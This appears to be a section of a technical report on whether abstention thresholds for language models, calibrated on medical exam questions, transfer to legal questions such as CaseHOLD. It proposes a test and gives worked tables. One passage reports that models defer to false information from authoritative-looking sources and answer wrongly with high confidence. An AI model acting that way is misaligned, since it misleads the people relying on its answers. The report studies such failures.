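### Differences that could break the transfer

Even if a model is equally calibrated in both fields, the meaning of a probability margin depends on the number of answer options. Insurance disputes have two possible verdicts, medical exam questions usually have four or five options, and CaseHOLD questions have five. With a threshold of 0.30, a yes-or-no answer passes only if its top probability is at least 0.65. With five options, an answer can pass with a top probability of 0.44 if the other four share the rest equally. For a calibrated model, the risk of error in an answer that passes is therefore at most 35% with two options and 56% with five. Researchers can remove this difference from a test by dropping options at random until both sets have the same number, but it remains in practice.

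In both medicine and law, the right answer can be missing from the list of options, and how often this happens depends on how the list is built. A medical exam always includes the right answer, but a search tool that retrieves five cases may leave it out. So may a diagnostic system that lists five diseases, as Jiang and colleagues' rankings of rare diseases illustrate.

Whether an answer is correct depends more on jurisdiction and date in law than in medicine. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) contrasts medical claims, which rest on fairly stable biology, with legal ones, which depend on place, time and the rank of the source. Suppose a model has learned that a claim expires after six years, and a legislature shortens the period to four. The same question produces the same logits and margin before and after the change, so no threshold can detect that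 the answer has become wrong. Medical answers also vary, since treatment guidelines change and licensing exams differ between countries, but fewer of them become wrong on a fixed date.

Looking up the current law may not solve the problem. Molfetta and colleagues found that models tended to rely on false information from an authoritative-looking source even when it conflicted with what they had learned. A wrong answer based on such a source could therefore have a large margin.

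Experts disagree in both fields, which limits how low the measured error rate can go. If 60% of qualified lawyers favour one reading of a clause and a single lawyer labels each answer, a model that always picks the majority reading will be marked wrong 40% of the time. Arbel and Hoffman also quote critics who argue that legal meaning has no accessible ground truth, and they designed their experiment with hidden terms partly as a reply. Without an agreed answer, an engineer can still test whether the model's answers flip or measure how often they agree with a panel's.

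The difference between exams and practice may matter as much as the difference between medicine and law. In the rheumatology study, JEV's probabilities were close to its accuracy on exam questions but too high on case descriptions from the same specialty, although there were only 52 cases. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026), a single cut-off kept 18.5% of JEV's answers on one medical task and 86.4% on another. CaseHOLD uses real court opinions, but in legal practice a cited case may also have been overruled, come from the wrong jurisdiction or not exist.

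Findings about model size may not carry over from medicine to law either. Bentegeac and colleagues found that the larger models were better calibrated on medical exams. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024), which tested older text classifiers on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, found that larger models tended to be more overconfident than their smaller versions. The type of model, rather than the field, could explain the difference.

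If the model makes more errors in law than in medicine, as in *Chinese Decision*, a threshold from medicine is more likely to be too loose than too strict. *SCOPE* (2026) reports this pattern for language models that judge other models' responses. With a target error rate of 10%, thresholds from an easier benchmark produced error rates of up to 20% on harder ones. Thresholds moved from harder to easier benchmarks produced error rates of 3.5% to 6.7%, so they withheld more answers than necessary. These results do not cover medicine or law, and the size of the effect there is unknown.

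### A transfer test

A useful test needs one open-weight model, one prompt format and about 1,000 labelled questions in each field, plus a separate set of medical questions for choosing the threshold. The licensing questions and CaseHOLD would be suitable, with four options per question. The engineer records the probabilities of all the options, chooses the medical threshold, and confirms it on fresh medical questions. The engineer then keeps the threshold the same while the model answers the legal questions.

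The engineer reports coverage, residual error and AUROC for law and medicine side by side, along with the share of wrong answers and the share of right answers that the threshold flags. These two shares help to separate a change in the error base rate from a failure of the margin. The table uses the error base rates from *Chinese Decision* and an invented flag. For AUROC, the flag is a score with only two values.

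| | Medicine | Law, only the base rate changes | Law, the margin also fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error base rate | 8.8% | 22.8% | 22.8% |
| Wrong answers flagged | 70% | 70% | 35% |
| Right answers flagged | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Coverage | 80.2% | 72.5% | 80.4% |
| Residual error | 3.3% | 9.4% | 18.4% |
| AUROC of the flag | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.60 |

If residual error in law is close to 9.4% and the AUROC is unchanged, the higher error base rate explains the result, and the odds correction should give a suitable new threshold. If residual error is near 18.4% and the AUROC has fallen, the margin separates right answers from wrong ones less well than it did in medicine. Coverage in that case is almost the same as in medicine, so a team monitoring only coverage would miss the failure.

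If the AUROC stays the same but the threshold flags many more of both the right and the wrong answers, the scale of the margins has probably changed, and a new threshold can fix that. If coverage falls while residual error stays the same, the legal set may contain more hard questions. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a study of detecting misbehaviour in AI systems, reports good ranking with poor calibration. The median AUROC was 0.905, but JEV's mean probability typically missed the true frequency by 12.5 percentage points. Correcting for the new frequency without labels made the results worse. A threshold fitted on ten labelled items improved the results on most benchmarks when they were scored against the original labels, but not when they were scored against labels that had been checked.

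Next, the engineer refits the threshold on 50, 100 and 300 legal examples and tests each version on the remaining ones. Small samples vary a lot, so each size needs several random draws. *MedJev* (2026) uses ten per size to measure how local labels improve calibration. The engineer also compares each refitted threshold with the frozen one and with the odds correction, because if the correction works as well as refitting on 300 examples, it would save most of the labelling.

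Fifty or 100 examples can reveal a large failure but can rarely certify a good threshold. Suppose the limit on residual error is 10%, with 95% confidence, and the threshold accepts 60% of answers:

| Legal examples | Accepted answers | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true residual error is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0 | 21% |
| 100 | 60 | 1 | 19% |
| 300 | 180 | 11 | about 80% |

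These figures apply to one threshold fixed in advance. Skipping the statistical bound because there are so few examples is risky. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), thresholds chosen only to meet the error target on the calibration sample also met it on new items in 20 of 40 cases, compared with 39 of 40 for thresholds chosen with Learn then Test. The four domains included news headlines and financial tweets, but not medicine or law.

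If the problem is the error base rate or the scale of the margins, the refitted thresholds should stabilize as the sample grows and meet the target while still letting the model answer a useful share of questions. If the margin no longer separates correct answers from incorrect ones, residual error will stop falling as the threshold rises, and even 300 examples will produce either no acceptable threshold or one that withholds nearly every answer. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports a legal test in which a Qwen model found none of the void clauses in a set of contracts at the usual cut-off of 0.5, and tuning the cut-off on 1,000 examples raised its F1 only to 0.179.

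Applying the same threshold to another medical dataset, such as an exam from a different country or a set of case descriptions, shows how much performance drops after any change of dataset. Only a larger drop on CaseHOLD would point to a cause specific to law. Repeating the legal test with the correct holding removed from some questions shows whether the flag can detect that the right answer is missing. The engineer should report those questions separately because every holding the model picks for them is wrong.

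A system that receives feedback on its answers after deployment can keep adjusting its threshold. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) simulated a stream of questions that moved from general knowledge to medicine. Its method kept residual error close to the 10% target, but less efficiently after the move. Feedback may come slowly in legal work, since a wrong citation can go unnoticed until an opponent or a judge checks it.

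When the margin itself is a poor signal, labelled legal examples can be more useful for improving the model's probabilities than for moving the threshold. Demir trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 labelled CaseHOLD items, which took about 90 minutes on one graphics processor. Training cut the calibration error from 0.504 to 0.023 and raised the AUROC for detecting a missing holding from 0.658 to 0.889. The trained model still picked a holding in 38% of the items where none was correct, so a lawyer would still have to read the cases it cited.
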